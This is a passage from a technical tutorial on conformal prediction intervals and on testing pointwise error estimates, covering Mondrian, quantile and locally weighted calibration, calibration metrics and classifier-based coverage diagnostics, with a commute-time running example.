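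Calibrating each group separately makes the multiplier less stable. The guarantee averages over possible held-out sets, but an analyst has only one. The actual coverage in a group typically lies within about one percentage point of 90% with 900 held-out cases, and within about three points with 100. A group with fewer than nine held-out cases gets an infinite 90% interval. Noisy regions often have the least data, so the groups that most need their own calibration may be the hardest to calibrate.

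If the groups are not known in advance, an analyst can form them from the estimated spread, for example by dividing the cases into thirds from low to high. Dewolf and colleagues did this on six real data sets, which ranged in size from 372 construction projects to 9,568 power plant records. They combined four ways of estimating the spread (quantile networks, quantile forests, networks that predict a mean and variance, and ensembles of such networks) with several kinds of calibration, and repeated each combination on ten random splits.

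Mondrian calibration kept coverage near 90% in all three groups, as expected, because it was calibrated on the same groups that the test used. With a single multiplier for all inputs, coverage was sometimes far above 90% and sometimes far below. The direction varied between data sets and between models, and no form of normalisation reliably gave the right coverage. If an estimated scale puts quiet and noisy inputs in the same group, 90% coverage in that group can still hide too much coverage for the quiet inputs and too little for the noisy ones. Dewolf and colleagues note that on real data they couldn't tell whether poor coverage came from bad intervals or from badly formed groups.

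People also belong to several groups at once. Six age bands, two sexes and ten districts make 18 groups but 120 combinations, and 1,000 held-out patients provide only about eight per combination. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid dividing the data this finely. Their limit on the error is a sum of terms, one for each group the patient belongs to:

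$$g(x)=\sum_{G\,\ni\,x}\beta_G.$$

They fit the terms by quantile regression on the held-out errors, using the pinball loss at level $1-\alpha$. Because each group has its own term, minimizing this loss balances the weighted counts of errors above and below the limit within each group, leaving a share $\alpha$ of that group's errors above it.

Fitting the limit to held-out errors alone can lead to serious undercoverage, because a flexible limit follows those errors too closely. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include the new case in the fit, with a trial value for its unknown outcome, and keep the trial values whose errors are within the fitted limit. A randomised version has exactly 90% coverage in every chosen group. Without randomisation, coverage in a group $G$ is at least $1-\alpha$ and at most

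$$1-\alpha+\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(m+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X\in G)}.$$

With 18 groups and a district that has a tenth of the patients, the excess is at most 1.8 percentage points when 10,000 patients are held out. With 1,000 held out, the bound is 18 points, which is too loose to exclude any possible value.

The same method can maintain coverage when the mix of inputs changes, as long as the analyst specifies the possible changes in advance by including suitable terms in $g$. For instance, if the groups are quiet and noisy inputs, coverage stays at 90% when noisy inputs become more common, provided the mix within each group stays the same.

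*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports prediction sets that were significantly larger than optimal in its experiments, and attributes this partly to the stronger guarantee. Another drawback it cites is the computation needed to find a new limit for every test case. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the Mondrian approach to overlapping groups that can depend on the outcome as well as the input.

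### Calibrating predicted quantiles

An analyst can also start from predicted quantiles instead of a prediction and a scale. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, fit a lower quantile $\hat q_{\text{lo}}$ and an upper quantile $\hat q_{\text{hi}}$ on the training part, for example at 5% and 95%. For each held-out case they compute

$$E_i=\max\{\hat q_{\text{lo}}(X_i)-Y_i,\ Y_i-\hat q_{\text{hi}}(X_i)\}.$$

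$E_i$ is the distance from the outcome to the nearer limit of the predicted interval, with a minus sign if the outcome is inside the interval. Let $d$ be the $k$-th smallest of these values. The final interval runs from $\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x)-d$ to $\hat q_{\text{hi}}(x)+d$. The marginal guarantee is the same as before, and $d$ can be negative, which narrows intervals that were too wide.

Suppose the predicted quantiles are 27 and 33 minutes at 6:00, and 32 and 63 minutes at 8:30. If $d$ is 1.5 minutes, the 6:00 interval grows by half, from 6 to 9 minutes, and the 8:30 interval by a tenth, from 31 to 34 minutes. Adding a constant works if the quantiles are off by the same number of minutes everywhere, but it doesn't correct a proportional error. If both predicted half-widths in the running example are half what they should be, normalisation doubles them and coverage is 90% in both groups,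 whereas adding a constant gives about 92% at quiet inputs and 74% at noisy ones. In simulations by Dewolf and colleagues, multiplying the standard deviation by five left normalised intervals unchanged but ruined the coverage of intervals corrected by a constant.

Romano and colleagues compared the methods on eleven data sets, including use of health care, bike rentals and comments on Facebook posts. They made 20 random splits of each, with 40% of the cases for training, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing. The lengths of the 90% intervals, in units of the average absolute outcome, were:

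| Model | Single width | Normalised | Calibrated quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.24 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Neural network | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.40 |

Average coverage was between 89.9% and 90.4% for all six. The calibrated quantiles did best on ten of the eleven data sets. Neural network quantiles without calibration covered only 88.5%, with an average length of 1.49.

Some of the advantage probably comes from skewed outcomes. Many posts get no comments and a few get hundreds, so an interval that is symmetric around the mean wastes length on negative numbers. Tuning may also have helped, because Romano and colleagues used cross-validation to choose quantile levels for the random forests that would keep the intervals short. But they measured only average length and marginal coverage, and intervals that are short on average may still be the wrong length at some inputs. In the running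 example, the correct intervals are slightly longer on average than single-width intervals.

### Two objections to normalised intervals

Romano and colleagues repeat the observation by Lei and colleagues that normalised intervals are wider than necessary when the noise is constant. The excess grows as the scale estimate becomes more variable. If the errors are normal and the scale is the root mean square of 20 neighbours' errors, the intervals are about 4% wider on average than intervals of a single width. With seven neighbours, they are about 11% wider. An analyst who suspects that the noise varies may find 4% acceptable. Predicted quantiles are estimates too, so calibrating them is also likely to widen the intervals somewhat when the noise is constant.

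Romano and colleagues consider it more serious that the scale usually comes from errors on the training data, which are smaller than errors on new data. The multiplier can correct this only if the training errors are too small by the same factor everywhere. The commute model had 400 recorded drives at 8:30 and two at midnight. Its training errors were about the same size as its errors on new drives at 8:30, but 42% smaller at midnight. If nearly all held-out drives are also from 8:30, the multiplier stays near 1.64, and the 90% interval covers only about 66% of midnight drives.

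A neural network that fits its training data almost perfectly is an extreme case, because its scale would be close to zero everywhere. To prevent this, analysts often add a constant to the scale. Romano and colleagues added 1, in units of the average absolute outcome, and report that this improved the normalised intervals considerably. But the constant also makes the intervals more alike in width. Scales of 0.2 and 1, for example, become 1.2 and 2, so a fivefold difference shrinks to less than twofold. Dewolf and colleagues warn that such a constant causes strong bias unless the analyst tunes it carefully. The comparison may therefore understate what normalisation can do with a better scale.

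The normalised method's guarantee requires only that the scale be independent of the cases used for calibration. Romano and colleagues say that keeping the guarantee means fitting the scale to training errors, but an analyst can instead cross-fit within the training part or set aside a third part of the data for the scale. Dubey and colleagues used fresh simulations for their correction. The objection is thus a good argument against fitting the scale to training errors, which is common but which normalisation doesn't require.

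### Giving nearby cases more weight

An analyst can also leave the errors as they are and let the nearest held-out cases count most. Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, gives each held-out case a weight that falls with its distance from the new input $x$. The analyst sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and the half-width at $x$ is the first error at which the running total of the weights reaches the required share. The new case also has a weight, and its error is treated as infinite because it is unknown.

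This can lose even marginal coverage, although it seems a natural way to get the right coverage at each input. In one of Guan's examples, the outcome is constant at a central site and noisy at the sites around it. Suppose there are 20 outer sites, each close to the centre but not to the others. The centre has 31% of all cases and each outer site has 3.4%, so nine tenths of the cases near any outer site come from the centre, where the error is zero. The 90% interval at an outer site therefore has almost no width and misses nearly every outcome there, which leaves overall coverage at about 31%.

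Guan restores the guarantee by adjusting the required share. The method assigns a trial value to the new outcome and applies the local rule to the new case and every held-out case. It then finds the lowest share at which at least 90% of these cases fall within their own local limits. The required share can end up well above or below 90%.

Guan simulated data with inputs between −5 and 5. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 at the centre, fell to 0.16 towards the edges, then jumped to 2 in the outermost tenth of inputs. A single width with 95% marginal coverage would cover only about 67% of outcomes in that outer tenth. A neural network trained on 2,000 cases estimated the quantiles there poorly, and calibrating them with a constant only partly corrected them. Giving nearby cases more weight improved the intervals further and made them shorter on average, whether they were built from plain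 errors or from predicted quantiles.

Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, explain why plain weighting fails. A limit based on cases weighted around $x$ is valid for a new case drawn at random from the neighbourhood of $x$, but not necessarily for the case at $x$ itself. They instead draw a random point near $x$ and weight the held-out cases by their distance from that point. Relative to that point, the new input is a random draw from the neighbourhood, just like the weighted held-out cases, so the marginal guarantee holds. A drawback is that two drivers who leave at the same moment can get intervals of different widths, because their random points differ.

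Their method also has a guarantee for regions. Suppose the random point lies within a distance $h$ of the input and all cases within $h$ of that point get equal weight. In a ball of radius $r$ with evenly spread inputs and $d$ features, coverage is then at least

$$1-\alpha-\left[1-\left(1-\frac{2h}{r}\right)^{d}\right].$$

For departures within 30 minutes of 7:30 and an $h$ of 1.5 minutes, the guaranteed coverage is 80%. With 1,000 held-out drives spread over three hours, each interval is based on about 17 drives. Reducing $h$ to 0.3 minutes raises the guarantee to 88% but leaves about three drives, too few for a finite interval. With ten features and the same ratio of $h$ to $r$, the guarantee drops from 80% to 25%. These guarantees are for the worst case, and actual coverage may be much higher.

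### Errors that remain with unlimited data

Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, bring these methods into one framework. They bound the gap between actual and stated coverage at an input by the sum of three errors. The first comes from estimating the scale, quantiles or other quantities used to score prediction errors, and the second from calibrating on a finite number of cases. The third is the mismatch between the limit that calibration gives an input and the limit it needs.

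More data reduces the estimation and calibration errors if the estimates converge to the right values, but the mismatch can remain. With a single width, the intervals at noisy inputs stay too narrow however much data the analyst collects. Normalisation with the correct scale removes this mismatch, but not the one caused by a change in the shape of the noise distribution. In the mixture of normal and Laplace noise, 99% intervals need a half-width of 2.58 minutes for normal noise and 3.26 minutes for Laplace noise, but both get 2.91. Calibrated quantiles have no mismatch if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones, so their accuracy depends on how well the model learns the true quantiles.

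Local weighting reduces the mismatch by using a smaller neighbourhood, at the cost of a larger error from having fewer cases. For Guan's method and for Hore and Barber's, Min and colleagues find that the total falls, apart from logarithmic factors, at the rate

$$(nh^d)^{-1/2}+h,$$

where $n$ is the number of held-out cases and $h$ the size of the neighbourhood. With the best choice of $h$, halving this bound takes eight times as many cases for one feature and about 4,000 times as many for ten. Local weighting on all features is therefore practical only when there are few of them.

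Qiu, Yao and Yu (2026), in *Metric Conformal Prediction via the Conditional Expected Local Radius*, try to remove the effect of shape as well as scale. They measure how close each possible outcome is to the outcomes likely at a given input. For example, the five drives near 8:30 lasted 38, 44, 47, 52 and 64 minutes. The average distance to the nearest two is 1.5 minutes for an outcome of 46 minutes and 6 minutes for an outcome of 58. A small average means that the outcome lies where others are concentrated.

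The method then replaces this value with its rank among the values possible at the same input. If the estimates are right and the values vary continuously, the ranks are evenly spread between 0 and 1 at every input, so the same limit works for every input. In the mixture of normal and Laplace noise, this would give the correct half-widths of 2.58 and 3.26 minutes for the two kinds of input. If the outcomes form two clusters, the method can return two ranges and leave out the gap between them. It also works for outcomes that are not numbers, such as networks or points on a sphere, as long as a distance between them is defined.

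Qiu and colleagues estimate the distribution of outcomes with a random forest. Like the other methods, theirs has guaranteed marginal coverage, but coverage at individual inputs approaches the target only under smoothness conditions. In a simulation with 2,000 cases, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 for negative inputs and 0.1 for positive ones. Coverage was close to 90% over most of the range, and the intervals narrowed sharply where the noise dropped. When the outcomes split into two clusters at zero, coverage fell short for inputs just above zero. In a test with five and ten features, the forest had larger coverage errors than a rival method based on the correct assumption that the outcome depended on one weighted sum of the features.

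## Testing whether a pointwise error estimate is right

A single observed error is weak evidence of the typical error at its input, and most inputs never occur twice, so an analyst testing a local error scale has to pool errors from many inputs. Estimating a root mean squared error with a standard error of 10% takes about 50 cases if the errors are normal. A scale that is too low for some of those cases and too high for others can look right for the group as a whole, so the test result depends on how the analyst groups the cases. The analyst also has to use cases that played no part in fitting the model or in fitting or calibrating the scale.

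### The ceiling on correlation

An obvious test is to correlate the scale with the absolute realised errors. But even a perfect scale cannot reach a correlation of 1. Write the error as $e=s(x)\,Z$, where $s(x)$ is the true scale and $Z$ is standard normal noise, independent of the input. The mean of $|Z|$ is $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. The covariance is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s,|e|)=\mathbb{E}[s^2|Z|]-\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[s|Z|]=c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[s^2]-\mathbb{E}[s]^2\big)=c\,\operatorname{Var}(s),$$

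and the variance of $|e|$ is $\mathbb{E}[s^2]-c^2\,\mathbb{E}[s]^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(s,|e|)=\frac{c\,\operatorname{sd}(s)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[s^2]-c^2\,\mathbb{E}[s]^2}}.$$

In the running example, the scale $s(x)$ is 1 minute at 90% of inputs and 3 minutes at the other 10%. Its mean is 1.2, its standard deviation 0.6 and its mean square 1.8, so the correlation between $s(x)$ and $|e|$ is 0.48/0.94, or about 0.51. No estimate based on the same inputs can have a higher correlation, because $c\,s(x)$ is the best prediction of $|e|$ from those inputs.

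The ceiling depends on how much the true scale varies relative to its mean, and on the shape of the noise:

| Standard deviation of the scale, relative to its mean | Ceiling, normal noise | Ceiling, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (running example) | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.71 |

A reported correlation of 0.5 would thus be nearly perfect in the running example but only fair where the scale's standard deviation equals its mean. If the test set is large enough to rule out chance, a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 shows that the estimate can partly distinguish inputs with large errors from inputs with small ones, but not that the stated sizes are right. The running example has only two kinds of input, so every estimate that gives the noisy inputs a higher figure has the same correlation of 0.51, whether the figures are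 1 and 3 minutes or 1 and 1.01. A tiny correlation doesn't prove that an estimate is bad, either. The 0.071 that Bosnić and Kononenko found for breast cancer patients would be the best possible if the true scale's standard deviation were only about 5% of its mean.

Researchers interpret such figures very differently. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) quote one group of chemists who took rank correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence of a useful estimate, and another who took 0.52 as a reason not to trust the ranking. (A rank correlation uses each value's place in the order instead of the value itself.) Rasmussen and colleagues propose a reference value, for which the analyst draws artificial errors from normal distributions with the stated scales, computes the rank correlation, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The average is the rank correlation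 to expect if the stated scales are correct.

They tried this on nine random forests that predicted logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. They used the standard deviation of the trees' predictions as the scale. The observed rank correlations were between 0.10 and 0.14, and the reference values were between 0.18 and 0.21. An observed value below the reference suggests that the stated scales are more spread out than the errors justify, and in most of the forests the low scales were indeed too low and the high ones too high. Even so, a correlation of 0.14 can be useful. For the forest trained on the most data, the typical error in the group with the highest scales was still nearly twice that in the group with the lowest.

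A neural network for the same task had the opposite problem. Its scales came from each molecule's distance to the nearest training molecules, measured in the network's internal representation. The observed rank correlation was 0.23, but the reference was only 0.13 because the scales varied too little. Rasmussen and colleagues then refitted the formula that turned distances into scales. This raised the reference to 0.24 and left the observed correlation unchanged, because the order of the molecules stayed the same.

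### Confidence curves

A confidence curve shows how much accuracy an analyst would gain by acting only on the most reliable predictions. The analyst discards the 1%, 2%, 3% and so on of test cases with the highest scales and plots the RMSE of the rest. In the running example, discarding the noisy tenth, which the correct scale ranks highest, lowers the RMSE from 1.34 minutes to 1.00. After that the curve is flat because the remaining inputs are equally noisy.

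Many software packages compare this curve with an "oracle" that discards the cases with the largest realised errors. In the example, discarding the worst tenth this way would lower the RMSE to 0.88 minutes, which nobody could achieve without knowing the outcomes. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) recommends against the oracle and replaces it with a curve computed from artificial errors, drawn from the stated scales as for the reference correlation.

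The confidence curve depends only on the order of the cases, so scales of 2 and 6 minutes give the same curve as scales of 1 and 3. This reference also depends on the size of the scales. Artificial errors drawn from scales of 2 and 6 minutes would have an RMSE that falls from 2.68 to 2.00 minutes, far above the observed curve. Pernot prefers curves based on the RMSE to curves based on the MAE because the assumed noise distribution affects only the width of the artificial RMSE curve's margin of error, whereas it shifts the MAE curve itself.

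### Average calibration, consistency and adaptivity

A scale is calibrated if the errors have the size it states. Calibration tests use the standardised error $z=e/s(x)$, with $s(x)$ now standing for the stated scale. If that scale is the true root mean squared error at $x$, then $z^2$ averages 1 there. (For an error model that predicts the mean absolute error, the average of $|z|$ should be 1 instead.) Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguishes three versions of this requirement:

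- *Average calibration*: the mean of $z^2$ over all test cases is close to 1.
- *Consistency*: the mean of $z^2$ is close to 1 among cases with the same stated scale, whatever that scale is.
- *Adaptivity*: the mean of $z^2$ is close to 1 at every value of the input features.

An estimate can pass one test and fail another. Here are four estimates for the running example:

| Scale at quiet and noisy inputs | Correlation with absolute error | Mean $z^2$, all inputs | Mean $z^2$, quiet | Mean $z^2$, noisy |
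|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (correct) | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.20 and 1.55 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 3.75 |
| 1.34 and 1.34 (RMSE) | undefined | 1.00 | 0.56 | 5.00 |

The scale of 1.34 minutes everywhere is the model's global RMSE, so it passes average calibration by construction. It is also consistent, because every case has the same stated scale and there is only one group to check. But it isn't adaptive, because the mean squared error at noisy inputs is five times what the scale implies. The scales of 1.20 and 1.55 minutes reach the highest possible correlation and the right average, but the scale at noisy inputs is still about half what it should be.

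A scale can vary from case to case and be consistent without being adaptive. Suppose half of all mornings are wet, and the typical error at 8:30 is 6 minutes on dry days and 12.8 on wet ones. An estimate based only on departure time would be 10 minutes, which is right for 8:30 drives overall. Its 90% intervals would cover 99% of drives on dry days and 80% on wet ones. Sorting the cases by estimated scale would never reveal this difference, but sorting them by rainfall would, even if rainfall isn't one of the model's inputs.

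Someone with a single prediction needs adaptivity, but according to Pernot, most studies in chemistry and materials science test only average calibration and consistency. Average calibration alone is a weak test. In a primer, Pernot re-examined predictions of materials properties from several kinds of model, whose scales had already been recalibrated. Nearly all passed the average test, but none of those examined in detail was consistent across the range of scales, although the scales were off by no more than a factor of two.

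Rasmussen and colleagues trained a network to predict ionisation energies (the energy needed to remove an electron from a molecule) and the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainties had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the errors, higher than any of the estimates for logP. They were also well calibrated on average, since the variance of the standardised errors was 1.03. But the actual RMSE rose by only about 0.27 eV for each extra electronvolt of predicted uncertainty. The large uncertainties were far too large, although the small ones were about right.

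### A test of adaptivity on 13,885 molecules

Pernot tested adaptivity on a neural network's predictions of atomisation energy, the energy needed to split a molecule into separate atoms. The mean of $z^2$ over all 13,885 test molecules was 0.96. Pernot sorted the molecules by one variable at a time, divided them into 100 groups of equal size, and computed a 95% confidence interval for the mean of $z^2$ in each group. For a perfect scale, about 95 of the 100 intervals should contain 1.

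When the molecules were sorted by stated scale, 86 of the intervals did. This is a mild failure at most, because confidence intervals for such small groups are often a little too narrow. Only 60 did when the molecules were sorted by molecular mass, and 62 when they were sorted by the share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. The failures by mass were also next to each other, whereas chance would scatter them across the whole range. For molecules lighter than about 120 daltons, the mean of $z^2$ was often around 0.5, so the stated scales were about 1.4 times too large.

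A chemist using these error scales to screen light molecules would reject good predictions as too uncertain. The overall mean does not show this because most of the molecules weigh between 120 and 130 daltons, where the scales are mostly right.

The analyst has to choose the grouping variable, and a poor choice can hide real problems or show false ones. Random groups rarely isolate a problem region, as Pernot notes. Grouping by the true outcome makes even a good error estimate look wrong. For example, drives that took over an hour will mostly have taken longer than predicted, however good the error estimate is, because their long duration is the result of a large error. The groups must therefore depend only on what was known before the outcome.

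Distance from the training data is a natural variable to test an error estimate against. *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity* reports that its stated uncertainties rose with a chemical's distance from its five nearest neighbours in the training set. A test of adaptivity also has to check whether the actual errors rose by as much.

### When a few errors dominate the average

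A second test of average calibration compares the mean squared error with the mean squared scale. If the scale is correct, this test should agree with the test based on the mean of $z^2$. In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024), Pernot applied both tests to nine published sets of predictions in chemistry and materials science, and they disagreed on five. In three of those five, the result of one test was almost exactly on the borderline, while the other two disagreements were clear.

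The atomisation energies were one of the borderline cases. The mean of $z^2$ was 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.01, but the RMSE was 26% higher than the root mean squared scale, with a confidence interval from 0.1% to 68%. The second interval is so wide for nearly 14,000 molecules that a handful of them must dominate the result.

The cause is heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Squaring makes these values even larger. Dividing each error by its own scale to get $z$ before squaring helps if large errors mostly come with large scales, so Pernot recommends the mean of $z^2$. In simulations with perfectly calibrated scales, a valid test should reject 5% of data sets. When the scales had heavy tails, the comparison of mean squares rejected over 20% in the most extreme case, while the test using the mean of $z^2$ was unaffected.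 When the noise itself had very heavy tails, both tests wrongly rejected more than 30%.

With 100 cases, the mean of $z^2$ has a standard error of about 0.14 if the errors are normal and 0.22 if they follow the Laplace distribution. For some heavier-tailed distributions, the theoretical standard error is infinite. Splitting the cases into smaller groups by scale doesn't solve this problem. It removes extreme scales within each group, but Pernot found that the standardised errors remained about as heavy-tailed as before.

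Counting how often intervals contain the outcome avoids the difficulty, because an error of 1,000 minutes counts as one miss, just like an error of 20. But coverage doesn't measure how large the misses are. An analyst who cares about rare, very large errors needs a lot of data to learn much from either kind of test.

### How the number of bins changes the score

To summarise consistency in one number, researchers often use a binned calibration error that Levi and colleagues proposed, also called the expected normalised calibration error. The analyst sorts the cases by stated scale, divides them into $N$ bins, and computes

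$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{RMS scale}_i-\text{RMSE}_i|}{\text{RMS scale}_i},$$

where the RMS scale is the root mean square of the stated scales in bin $i$. Sorting by an input feature turns the same formula into a measure of adaptivity.

The score depends on the number of bins even when the scale is perfect. The RMSE in each bin varies by chance, and because the formula takes absolute values, deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. With 5,000 cases and normal errors, a perfect scale would score about 2.5% with 10 bins and 8% with 100. To interpret a score of 5%, the analyst therefore needs to calculate what a perfect scale would score with the same bins.

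Wide bins have the opposite effect and hide real mistakes. For the scales of 1.20 and 1.55 minutes in the table above, with unlimited data, the score is 8% with a single bin, 21% with two equal bins and 24% with ten, because only the ten-bin division separates the noisy inputs from the quiet ones. Pernot's primer found that published plots with few bins and no error bars often made consistency look better than it was.

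A low score is also weak evidence of how reliable the error estimates are for inputs unlike the training data. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* found that networks that output a mean and a variance had well-calibrated scales by this measure but did poorly on measures of generalisation to unseen data. No method in the comparison did well on all four measures.

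### Training a classifier to predict the misses

Sorting by one feature at a time misses problems that arise from combinations of features, and dividing the data by many features at once leaves too few cases in each group. For prediction intervals, an analyst can instead train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether an interval will contain the outcome. If 90% intervals have 90% coverage at every input, the best possible forecast is 90% for every case. A classifier that does better than this constant forecast on new cases must have found inputs where coverage is wrong.

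Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn this into a score. Let $I_i$ be 1 if interval $i$ contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h(x_i)$ be the forecast of a classifier trained on other cases. The version they recommend is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\operatorname{sign}\big(h(x_i)-0.9\big)\,(I_i-0.9).$$

Among 1,000 single-width intervals in the running example, those at quiet inputs contain about 42 more outcomes than 90% coverage would give, and those at noisy inputs contain about 42 fewer. A classifier that tells the two kinds of input apart scores (42 + 42)/1,000, or 8.4%, which is the average distance between actual coverage and 90%.

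The classifier only has to judge whether coverage at an input is above or below 90%. Each wrong judgement lowers the score, so the score can exceed the true average distance between coverage and 90% only by chance. A high score is good evidence of a problem, but a low one could mean either that coverage is even or that the classifier is weak.

Braun and colleagues compared the score with older measures on simulated data with eight features, where the noise depended on only one of them. They used 1,500 test cases and two kinds of 90% interval, one with a single width and one with exactly the right width at every input:

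| Measure | Ideal value | Single width | Correct widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | 0 | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average gap between clusters | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Coverage in the worst slice | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

For the single width, the true average distance was 0.098. The second measure divides the inputs into clusters and averages how far each cluster's coverage is from 90%. It gave nearly the same result for both kinds of interval, because the clusters mixed inputs with low and high noise. The third searches for the slice of the input space with the worst coverage. With eight features to search, it found slices where coverage was low by chance, even when every interval was correct. An analyst can guard against this by measuring coverage in the chosen slice on new cases, as Zhao and colleagues did for tabular foundation models.

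On eight real data sets, the clusters recovered on average 34% of the largest score any method found. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, recovered 69%, and the best tabular foundation model recovered 73%. Braun and colleagues suggest LightGBM as the default.

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a classifier to estimate the coverage at each input. The method fits the intervals on half of the data and records whether each interval contains the true value on the other half. It then trains a classifier on these records and adjusts the classifier's forecasts to match the observed frequencies. It repeats this over five random splits. The paper's index is the average distance between the estimated coverage and 90%, divided into separate parts for coverage that is too low and too high.

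One example predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Intervals of one width had close to 90% coverage overall but too little during commuting hours, when demand varies most. Normalised intervals and calibrated quantiles both reduced this shortfall, and calibrated quantiles had the most even coverage through the day. In simulations with 2,000 cases, ranking nine ways of building intervals by the index gave much the same order as ranking them by true coverage, with a weighted rank agreement between 0.78 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

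The index is better suited to comparing methods than to judging a single one. It measures how far the estimates are from 90%, so random error in the estimates raises it. If each estimate were in effect an average over 50 cases, the index would be about 3.4 percentage points even with 90% coverage everywhere. Braun and colleagues' score doesn't have this bias, because it checks the classifier's forecasts against cases the classifier wasn't trained on.

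Both methods need many misses to learn from, and Zhou and colleagues put the minimum at roughly 800 cases. If half of these are used for evaluation, each half contains about 40 misses for 90% intervals, but only about four for 99% intervals. The type of classifier also matters, as logistic regression did badly when coverage depended non-linearly on the inputs. As with any test, a good score doesn't guarantee conditional coverage.

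### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least data, since a failure there often explains failures later on.

1. Plot the standardised errors against the stated scale and the most important features. If their average is clearly above or below zero in some region, the prediction itself needs correcting there before the scale is worth testing. The plot also shows whether a few extreme errors will dominate any average.
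2. Compute the mean of $z^2$ over all cases, with a confidence interval from resampling. If extreme errors dominate, measure the coverage of 50%, 90% and 99% intervals instead. Multiplying the scale by a constant will correct a wrong average, but the later checks then need cases that didn't help to choose the constant.
3. Draw the confidence curve and its simulated reference. If both are nearly flat, the estimate itself states nearly the same error everywhere, and the next checks will show whether that is right. If only the observed curve is flat, the estimate claims differences that the errors don't bear out.
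4. Group the cases by stated scale, with at least 100 in each group, and compute the mean of $z^2$ or the coverage in each. With 300 test cases, this allows only three groups.
5. Do the same for features chosen before looking at the errors, beginning with those that matter most for the decision. For a clinic, these might be age and diagnosis. Of 20 groups, one will fall outside its 95% confidence interval by chance on average, so several neighbouring groups that deviate in the same direction are stronger evidence than a single one.
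6. With about 800 cases or more, train a classifier to predict the misses. If it points to a region with poor coverage, collect new cases from that region and measure the coverage again.
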